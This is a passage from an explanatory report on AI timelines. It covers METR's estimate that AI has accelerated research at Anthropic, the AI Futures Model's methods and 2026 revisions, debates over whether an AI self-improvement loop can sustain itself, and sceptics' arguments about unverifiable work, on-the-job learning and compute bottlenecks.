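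If staff still overstate by the same factor of 2.5, the 12-fold gain they report is really about fivefold. By Greenblatt's relation, a fivefold gain would make progress 1.9 times as fast, the same as the AECI estimate. The match is suggestive at most, because every step in the calculation is a guess.

Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reporting, but coding is only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this still implies that AI has more than doubled each researcher's output. A simple model illustrates the argument by assuming that 1% more code adds s% to a researcher's output, where s is the share of time spent coding. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8 to the power s, which is 2 if coding takes a third of the time and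 2.8 if it takes half.

Kwa assumes that AI-written code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. If AI uses two lines where a person would use one, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the uplift in the simple model falls to between 1.6 and 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

### Research that AI leads

Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its research work Claude does from start to finish under human supervision. Rodriguez reports that the share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. Todd extrapolated the trend and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

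The share of research that Claude does is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If Claude takes over a quarter of the work and needs no human time for it, the staff can finish the rest in three quarters of the time, so research goes only 1.33 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, unless computing power ran short first. A steady rise in the index could therefore bring little acceleration for a long time and then a great deal.

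Todd's extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to hand over to AI than the first. McCandlish's summary of METR's findings gives some reason to doubt this, since METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The index may also include work that nobody would have done without AI. One researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions because people can give Claude ten ideas and see what works, but some of those ideas would probably not have been worth a week of a person's time.

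METR heard that AI currently speeds up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people. In its May review, METR had criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before automating it.

The rising success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports don't measure how fast its research as a whole is moving, because the value of a success depends on what the researcher would have done otherwise. The company says it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

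The best available comparison of capability growth uses OpenAI's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen only slightly faster than on Epoch AI's. This gives no sign that the rate of growth at OpenAI has doubled, but it can't rule that out, because the two scales differ and OpenAI's earlier rate on its own scale is missing.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's figure of 80% implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Progress without AI would then run at 1.2 times the old rate, and 2 / 1.2 is about 1.7. Under Greenblatt's relation, this speed-up would correspond to AI making the company's staff about 3.5 times as fast.

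METR bases its public case for this share partly on timing. Scores began to rise faster around October 2025, just when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts any of them can explain why it has lasted so long.

This argument is weakest at its start. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. When Claude Mythos Preview came out well above the earlier trend, Anthropic attributed the advances it could identify to people working without significant help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to past results and tested which better predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which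 are trained to work through a problem before answering. People had therefore sped up progress before AI could do much of the work, and they may have done so again.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, objected that the public report lacked rigour and that spending on compute had grown even faster than capabilities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

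Training compute that keeps growing fourfold a year produces steady progress. It would accelerate progress only if it grew faster, and METR found no such change. But Anthropic could also have spent more on experiments, staff, data and AI agents, and because of the redactions, outsiders cannot judge how much each contributed.

The disagreement is partly about how to count the computing power Anthropic uses to run the AI that assists its researchers. An economist can count an hour of Claude's work as spending, while METR counts its effect as acceleration due to AI. The distinction matters for forecasts to 2030 because spending growth will slow when money and chips run short, perhaps around 2028. If the acceleration comes from buying ever more of Claude's time, it will weaken then. It could continue if each new model gives researchers more help for the same money.

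### Whether progress has really doubled

The philosopher Toby Ord, however, attributes part of the rise in test scores to Mythos's much larger training run, since such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose an index that used to rise 14 points a year rises 27 in one year, or 1.9 times as much. If seven of those points came from a large run that the company won't repeat every year, the remaining 20 are 1.4 times the old rate.

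That is a reasonable reading of a chart with few recent models on it. METR tried other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly always got an answer of about two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may well be right, but readers have to trust METR on the point in dispute.

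The estimate would also be too high if Anthropic had improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. For example, a company whose yearly gain rises from 10 points to 19 is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast as a rival that gains a steady 14 points a year. Anthropic's speed-up does look smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the doubling using public data but ended up convinced by it.

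The AECI mostly covers tasks that a program or another AI model can grade, which is a harder problem for forecasts of AGI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) calls this the difference between narrow and broad capabilities. AI could become much better at the benchmarks that AI researchers work on without improving at most of what people are paid to do. AI research at Anthropic might then run at twice its old speed while AI tax advisers and lawyers improved no faster than before.

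The AECI can also miss real gains. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in August it put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics have not risen much faster, even though AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize problems. METR also says it may have underweighted signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, as well as the effect of automating more of the research.

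METR looked only 12 months ahead for bottlenecks, while a forecast for the end of 2030 has to cover four years. In Wu's model, acceleration can sustain itself only if the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is strong enough. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of less than 10%, the gains shrink and the acceleration fades, but if it leads to more than 10%, the gains grow. Before METR's assessment, Wu roughly estimated that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

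## Mathematical models that produce a date

Wu's estimate of the feedback loop did not include a year. To get one, forecasters write equations for how computing power, research and AI ability affect one another, then have a computer work through them step by step. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they run the simulation many times, drawing each input from a range they find plausible. If AI reaches a milestone by the end of 2030 in 40% of the runs, the estimated chance of reaching it by then is 40%.

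The main example is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised in April, August and November 2026. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced it, says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows one leading company. The company's effective compute grows as it buys chips and its researchers find better methods. As effective compute grows, its AI takes over more of the coding. The Automated Coder (AC) arrives when the company's AI, using 5% of its computing power, could replace all its human coders with no loss of output. Faster coding speeds up research, but with diminishing returns, because experiments still need chips.

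The company then gains more from better research taste than from faster coding. The model measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. In August the authors assumed that the best researchers get about four times as much as the median researcher. Improving an AI's taste from the median to the top level would therefore help roughly as much as running four times as many experiments. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when AI can do all the coding and match the best human researcher's taste.

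There is no long record of AI's research taste to extrapolate, so the authors assumed it would pass through the human range about as quickly as AI had on other measures. They have since seen early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste directly. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland then raised his estimate of how fast taste improves.

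The model tracks how fast AI improves itself without human researchers after SAR. It also converts research ability into general ability to date Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone closest to AGI. The authors call this conversion very rough. They have far better grounds for dating the automation of coding than for dating AI that beats the best lawyers.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

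The model depends on how much effective compute an AC requires, which nobody can measure in advance. The first version extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the length of task that the forecasters thought an AC would have to complete with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo set that length at three years, then cut it to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He had earlier wondered whether the required length might be as short as one month or as long as 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings, or more than three years at the same pace.

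The assumed shape of the trend affects the date even more. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, because they argue that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must reach infinity at some point. When Kokotajlo replaced this accelerating curve with steady doubling and kept his other inputs the same, his AC date moved from 2029 to 2034. Steady doubling every four months gave 2030.

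In August the authors added revenue to the model. A leading company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points its models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the model can convert an estimate of revenue at a company that has just built an AC into an index score, and that score into a date. Because revenue is tied to ability rather than time, the model can account for a chip shortage or faster research. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. The authors expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At that pace, a tenfold mistake about the AC company's revenue would move the date by a little over a year.

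They gave most weight to a third method, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The uplift an AC would provide is easier to estimate than its time horizon or revenue, but nobody has measured uplift well, even for today's AI.

All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three independent measurements would, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that gave dates they already believed. Lifland had seen the output of a simpler uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

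### The uplift calculation

That simpler model needs only three numbers and can be worked out by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. The one is subtracted because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

The assumption is easy to interpret if AI does part of the coding without taking up any human time and people do the rest at their old speed. An uplift of 2 then means that AI and people each do half the work. An uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work, or 19 times as much as people do. Uplift minus one is the ratio of AI's work to people's, so the assumption is that this ratio keeps doubling.

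If U is the uplift now, A the uplift an AC would give and D the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an AC at 20. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the resulting date as May 2028.

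All three numbers involve judgement. METR's follow-up trial found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2. Staff surveys also implied that uplift minus one was doubling every two months, or every three and a half after adjusting for an unusually strong new model. He chose five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. The full model's median uplift for an AC was 32, which he lowered to 20 because a company can use AI for coding less efficiently than it would use people.

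| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | February 2032 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

At the five-month rate, using the staff's figure of 4 instead of the trial's upper figure of 1.2 moves the AC date by about 20 months. Both figures describe AI that people were already using in the first half of 2026, so forecasters face a large uncertainty about current AI even before they make assumptions about future progress.

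The calculation is most sensitive to uplift, the input that is hardest to measure. A 100-hour coding job takes 96 hours with an uplift of 1.04 and 83 hours with an uplift of 1.2. A company could easily miss that difference, but it moves the AC date by a year. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

If staff exaggerate their gains by a constant factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct, but the starting point is wrong. If they always report five times the true gain, uplift minus one is five times too high in every survey, and the starting point is off by 2.3 doublings, or about a year at the five-month rate. If staff exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic, the doubling time is also wrong, and that error grows with the length of the forecast.

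The full model replaces the steady rate with the assumption that AI will eventually do all coding tasks, so the share left to people reaches zero at a definite date and uplift rises ever faster as that date approaches. The growth of effective compute can also change as AI speeds up research and as hiring or chip supply slows. These additions make the model more realistic, but they also require modelers to choose more numbers.

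| Input | What the data provide | What the authors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's measurements and their recent trend | The length an AC needs, and whether growth accelerates |
| Revenue | Past revenue and ECI scores | The revenue that would mark an AC, and when growth slows |
| Coding uplift | A small trial and staff surveys | The present value, between conflicting figures |
| Research taste | AI's progress on other measures, early direct tests | How far those results carry over to real research |
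| General ability | Very little | How quickly it follows research ability |

The authors also adjust the output by hand. In August, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because 70% felt too confident. The final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, four decades after Kokotajlo's. All three authors use the same equations, so these differences come from their inputs and adjustments.

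### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Past research gives some idea of how fast AI software will improve once AI does the research. Suppose researchers doubled their total effort over some period and AI software became four times as efficient, which is two doublings. If AI then replaced the researchers, each doubling of efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the ratio held, their doubled effort would bring two more doublings, so each round would bring more than the last. If doubling the effort had brought only half a doubling, each round would bring half as much as the one before, and all the rounds after the first doubling would add up to just one more.

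The loop can therefore speed up on its own only if AI's gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and found that software had probably improved faster, which favors a self-sustaining loop. However, companies were also multiplying their computing power in those years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra experiments that AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could not run.

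In the AI Futures Model with Lifland's December inputs, better research taste usually could not keep the loop accelerating without extra coding ability or chips. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. Each doubling took less time than the last in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, it took less than about 0.7 times as long, which was the ratio in the group's earlier model.

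These ratios produce very different timelines. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and 13 years when each takes 1.2 times as long. Progress in the model can still be fast with a weak loop, because the company keeps adding chips and coding ability. Lifland's December version still gave a 43% chance of going from an AC to superintelligence within three years. He raised that to 60% by judgement, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

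*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a further limit, which is the time each round of the loop takes. Growth can head for infinity at a definite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new model needs a three-month training run, a company gets at most four rounds a year, however clever its AI researchers are. Progress could still be faster than exponential, which would be enough to transform the world. The August version of the AI Futures Model accounts for this limit. Its simulated company now has to train a new model before it benefits from better methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

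### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson, who also worked out the prior based on failed years of research, built a model of the loop in 2023, and Epoch AI later built a similar one called GATE. Both estimate the compute needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain, as Cotra did. They divide AI research into many tasks and assume how much additional effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to all of them. As AI takes over tasks, it adds to the research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Unlike the AI Futures Model, both models cover research on chips as well as software.

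Davidson's main finding was that AI would advance quickly. According to a summary in Astral Codex Ten (2023), he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do 100%, with clearly superhuman AI a year later. If he is right, anyone who waits for AI to do a fifth of the economy's work before taking AGI seriously will have little time left.

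Adding the loop changed the forecast date about as much as correcting the ordinary inputs did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding it moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project puts the model's date at 2040 with Davidson's own settings, and in the late 2020s or early 2030s after updating it for the faster growth in computing power and algorithms since then. GATE's median settings give 2034. The weak point of both models is the comparison with the brain, which leaves the compute requirement uncertain by many factors of ten. More detail about the loop cannot narrow that uncertainty.

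### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Wu's measure, a loop that weak turns a 10% improvement into another 1% to 2%, but it would need to produce another 10% to sustain itself. Over all later rounds combined, the loop would increase the original gain by only 11% to 25%.

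Naam expects self-improving AI to arrive eventually and to be superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, but he doubts that it will run away without a major new idea. His case rests partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time, and AI that ran research alone would have to complete long chains of such tasks. Anthropic's figures showed Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely on its own. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

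METR's report two months later counts against the idea that AI gives researchers little help, but it doesn't directly refute Naam. METR estimated how much AI speeds up research now, while Naam's figure concerns how much more help each further improvement brings. If an AI assistant made a company 1.7 times as fast but further improvements added no more help, the speed-up would be large and the loop would have no strength. Two or three more estimates made with METR's method, some months apart, would show whether the help is growing. The modellers and Naam also disagree less than the headlines suggest. In Lifland's median case, research taste alone does not sustain the loop either, and fast progress depends on chips and coding ability as well.

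### titotal's critique of the 2025 model

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal sharply criticised this kind of modelling after going through the code behind *AI 2027*. That earlier model gave about 40% of its weight to a curve in which METR's time horizon doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time. The doubling times add up to 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date, so on this curve even AI that could manage only a nanosecond's work in early 2025 would reach an infinite horizon by early 2029.

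The forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10%, although the forecast depended heavily on it. titotal also applied the model's assumptions to past years. They implied that research in 2025 was going about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters believed that AI had sped it up by 3% to 30%. The write-up described a second method, which fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves.

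To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fitted METR's eleven points. The predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. In titotal's view, a model this poorly supported was a fair intellectual exercise, but nobody should have promoted it as rigorous research or based life decisions on it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several of the errors, paid titotal a $500 reward for finding them, and promised to correct the write-up. They rejected the main conclusion and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They also argued that people who have to plan for AI need some estimate, so a critic who rejects theirs should say which model is better. titotal declined to offer a model and recommended plans that would work under many different timelines.

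The model that replaced it in December supports part of the critique. The group found that the old version had effectively assumed that software research never gets harder, and that a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI. With median inputs, the new model put superhuman coders about five years later, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI. The group attributes roughly two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI before superhuman coders arrive, and one to counting the chips that experiments need. Slower expected growth in chips and staff accounts for about another year, as do changes to other inputs, mostly those for the time horizon.

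The August model keeps the accelerating horizon curve as an option but relies on it less. Its uplift method would pass titotal's test of the starting point, because a lower present uplift delays the AC. The complaint about judgement still applies.

### The November 2026 revision

Five days after METR reported on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030.

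METR's figures imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. In the August model, the chance of this was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. The authors responded with several simpler calculations.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
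| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A small model by Davidson, assuming software can improve itself without more chips | During 2027 |
| August model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Several of these methods leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research, which makes their dates conservative in that respect. But the six methods are not independent, because most rely on recent figures from Anthropic. If the company's progress in 2026 was a temporary burst, or its staff overrate their AI, several of the dates are too early.

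The last row, which needs the most careful reading, uses the August inputs but excludes every run in which the November speed-up did not match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would have reached that estimate. In the typical remaining run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That fits P-Zero's early results but is harder to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

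The surviving runs also tend to have a strong feedback loop, partly because the authors built in a link between fast progress in coding and fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo said in December that he wasn't sure the model was right to pair early dates with fast takeoffs. When an observation falls so far outside a model's predictions, the model may have the wrong inputs, but it may also have the wrong structure, in which case its few surviving runs are a poor guide. The authors looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, gave later dates, because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the surviving runs.

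The low end of METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic would undo much of the revision. If progress there were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI again accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.2, the same as the figure for May. At the high end, where progress is three times as fast, AI's contribution more than doubles the pace, and even the February date might be too late. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from narrowing the range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who is alarmed by the findings, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

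Some people who take the loop seriously think the authors went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the change comes from forecasters catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months, and he warns that small differences in acceleration can shift the date substantially.

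Whether AGI arrives by 2030 depends less on the exact month of SAR than on how quickly its successors master fields such as law, medicine and management. If SAR arrives at the end of 2028 instead of in 2027, they still have two years to do so. The 35% to 65% estimate for TED-AI assumes that they could do it within months, and it depends on a rough conversion from research ability to all other abilities.

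## Arguments that current methods will fall short of AGI

Sceptics doubt that AI skilled at AI research will go on to master law, medicine and management within months, or perhaps at all. Few of them now deny that AI is extraordinarily good at mathematics and coding. They think the method that produced these skills fails for most other work, or that AI lacks some ability that more computing power won't supply.

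### Work that nobody can check quickly

80,000 Hours thinks AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, but it also sets out what it considers the strongest case against:

1. AI's recent gains came largely from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check quickly.
2. Ill-defined tasks that take months and depend on context have no such answers, and they are missing from the training data.
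3. Most knowledge jobs consist largely of these tasks.
4. AI will therefore become superhuman at well-defined problems but remain an assistant in most jobs.

If so, research funding would eventually run out too. Once AI had automated all the work whose results can be checked, revenue would stop growing and free models would catch up with paid ones, so investors would have less reason to fund more research.

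The sceptics' case is supported by the fact that speeding up only part of a job limits the overall gain. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, she does the whole job only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double her speed. But if AI also made the other half, such as working out what to build, twice as fast, she would do the whole job 3.3 times as fast. That modest improvement at messier work would help her more than any further improvement at coding, so the sceptics' argument depends on AI failing to achieve it.

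There is some evidence that AI can also improve at tasks whose answers a program can't check. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it for that. Developers can also have AI grade answers to questions with no definite answer, because judging a business strategy is easier than devising one. 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times test from March 2026 in which most people preferred AI's writing to that of authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. No program can mark good prose, so AI can evidently improve without one. The test is much weaker evidence about work that takes months or depends on knowing a particular client.

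Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that his main remaining doubt concerns tasks that nobody can verify. Mowshowitz adds that people can break many such tasks into verifiable parts. That helps less when the difficulty is in choosing the parts.

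AI may also struggle to learn tasks whose results are easy to check. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of using ordinary websites, which AI has been slow to learn even though anyone can check whether an order went through. Its explanation is that a developer can set a thousand copies of a model to work on identical copies of a coding problem, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitations of popular sites, but so far this takes a lot of human labour. On this view, AI will improve slowly at any work it can't practise thousands of times, including much work with a clear result, such as winning a lawsuit.

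A second calculation supports the optimists. Increasing an agent's reliability from 90% to 99% per step raises its chance of finishing a 20-step task, such as booking a hotel, from 12% to 82%, so today's failures are a poor guide to how agents will perform in 2030. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they would need another decade of work. Two months later, he tried some new ones and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." His earlier prediction has failed for coding agents.

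The same arithmetic is less encouraging for long jobs. Over 200 steps, an agent that is 99% reliable succeeds only 13% of the time, and it needs 99.9% reliability to get back to 82%. An agent can close much of this gap by catching its own mistakes. One that gets 90% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors is effectively 99% reliable. But it has to notice an error before it can repair it, which is easier when a faulty program crashes than when bad advice to a client may not come to light for a year. The optimists' calculation therefore works best for tasks where errors show up quickly, and the sceptics have already conceded those tasks.

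### Learning on the job

Another objection is that language models don't learn from their work as people do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became its best-known advocate with his June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Employees often contribute little for their first six months and become valuable because they learn on the job. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't build up skill in the same way. Developers can't just keep training it on each day's work, because new training tends to overwrite old abilities. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), Patel called this a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect anyone to solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him.

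*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) also points to how AI companies spend their money. They pay a whole industry to build practice environments in which models learn to browse the web or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that these environments would soon be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close. Mowshowitz replies that the companies pay for them because this kind of training works.

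It works, but it takes an enormous amount of data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words or word fragments before adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Each extra skill, even one as modest as turning old documents into polished Word files, also needs examples from hundreds of experts. An economy has a very large number of such skills, many of them specific to one firm.

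The usual reply is that a model can learn within a session without changing its parameters, if it has enough room to hold what it has read. At the podcast's figure of roughly 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about 2 million words (26 weeks × 40 hours × 2,000). A model that could hold all of that and use it as well as an employee uses her experience might not need to learn by changing its parameters. Amodei takes roughly this view, and said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

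With less than a month of 2026 left, Patel's prediction has held up better than Douglas's. In October, 80,000 Hours still listed current systems' inability to learn from small amounts of data, or to keep updating from experience, among their biggest weaknesses.

Patel has nevertheless changed his forecast. In a video essay, he said AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* dates the essay to 13 November 2026. Patel now expects AI to be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

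In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks present systems are worse than people at almost everything, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he now believes AI can find the missing learning method itself. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, has plenty of results that a computer can check. For example, developers can measure how well a new design predicts unseen text, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. If AI gets as good at this research as the best people, Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

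Part of his reasoning is about speed. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel says that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and that automated researchers would work around the clock, so each would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours instead of 40 gives 42.) They would still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

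Patel's revision makes the sceptics' case harder to argue. In 2025 they could cite AI's failures in nearly any office job as evidence against AGI. If Patel is right, AI needs to master only one job, and its failures in others have very little effect on when AGI arrives.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that choosing a measure AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies with a study he funded of how companies have improved pretraining since 2019. Better data explained more of the progress than better network designs, and the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it well and generated more of it artificially. Machine-learning researchers can do both without knowing any other field. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it doesn't address specialised skills, each of which relies on hundreds of experts for knowledge that AI researchers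 don't have.

Direct evidence on whether AI can do AI research is mixed. METR thinks AI already speeds up research at Anthropic a good deal, mostly by assisting people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, concluded from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Their conclusion appears in an August 2026 post, which they list in *At a glance*.

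### Experiments, chips and customers

Ege Erdil argues that even a brilliant automated AI researcher would soon run short of computing power for experiments and data from the real world, because automating research multiplies only the ideas. Chips and real-world data become abundant once AI has spread through the economy and brought in the revenue to pay for them. On this account, wide automation has to come before very fast progress, whereas most short timelines put fast progress first. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) therefore gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

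According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists think AI developers can overcome a shortage of data by generating it artificially. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing simulated games. Optimists think AI could similarly create its own practice problems and virtual workplaces until it found a way to learn as efficiently as people, and would then need only a little real experience in each new field. The simulation is the weak step in this argument, because nobody can write complete rules for a hospital ward or a merger negotiation, as a programmer can for chess.

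Erdil also estimated that the jobs people can do remotely pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and took that as the revenue AI would earn by automating them. Extrapolating the chip designer Nvidia's sales put this seven or eight years away, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. So far, AI revenue has instead grown faster each year since 2024. From about $100 billion today, it would pass $20 trillion in late 2029 at the latest growth rate, or in 2031 if it only tripled each year. A shortage of chips may still slow it.

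His claim about efficiency has held up better. In early 2025, the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, no more than in 2023, even though models had become much more capable. A rough estimate for September 2026 is similar. OpenAI and Anthropic had the equivalent of 3 to 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year, they had 8 to 11 million by September 2026, and $100 billion in revenue works out to $9,000 to $12,000 per chip. Customers are buying far more AI, but revenue per chip is still about equal to what an average person produces.

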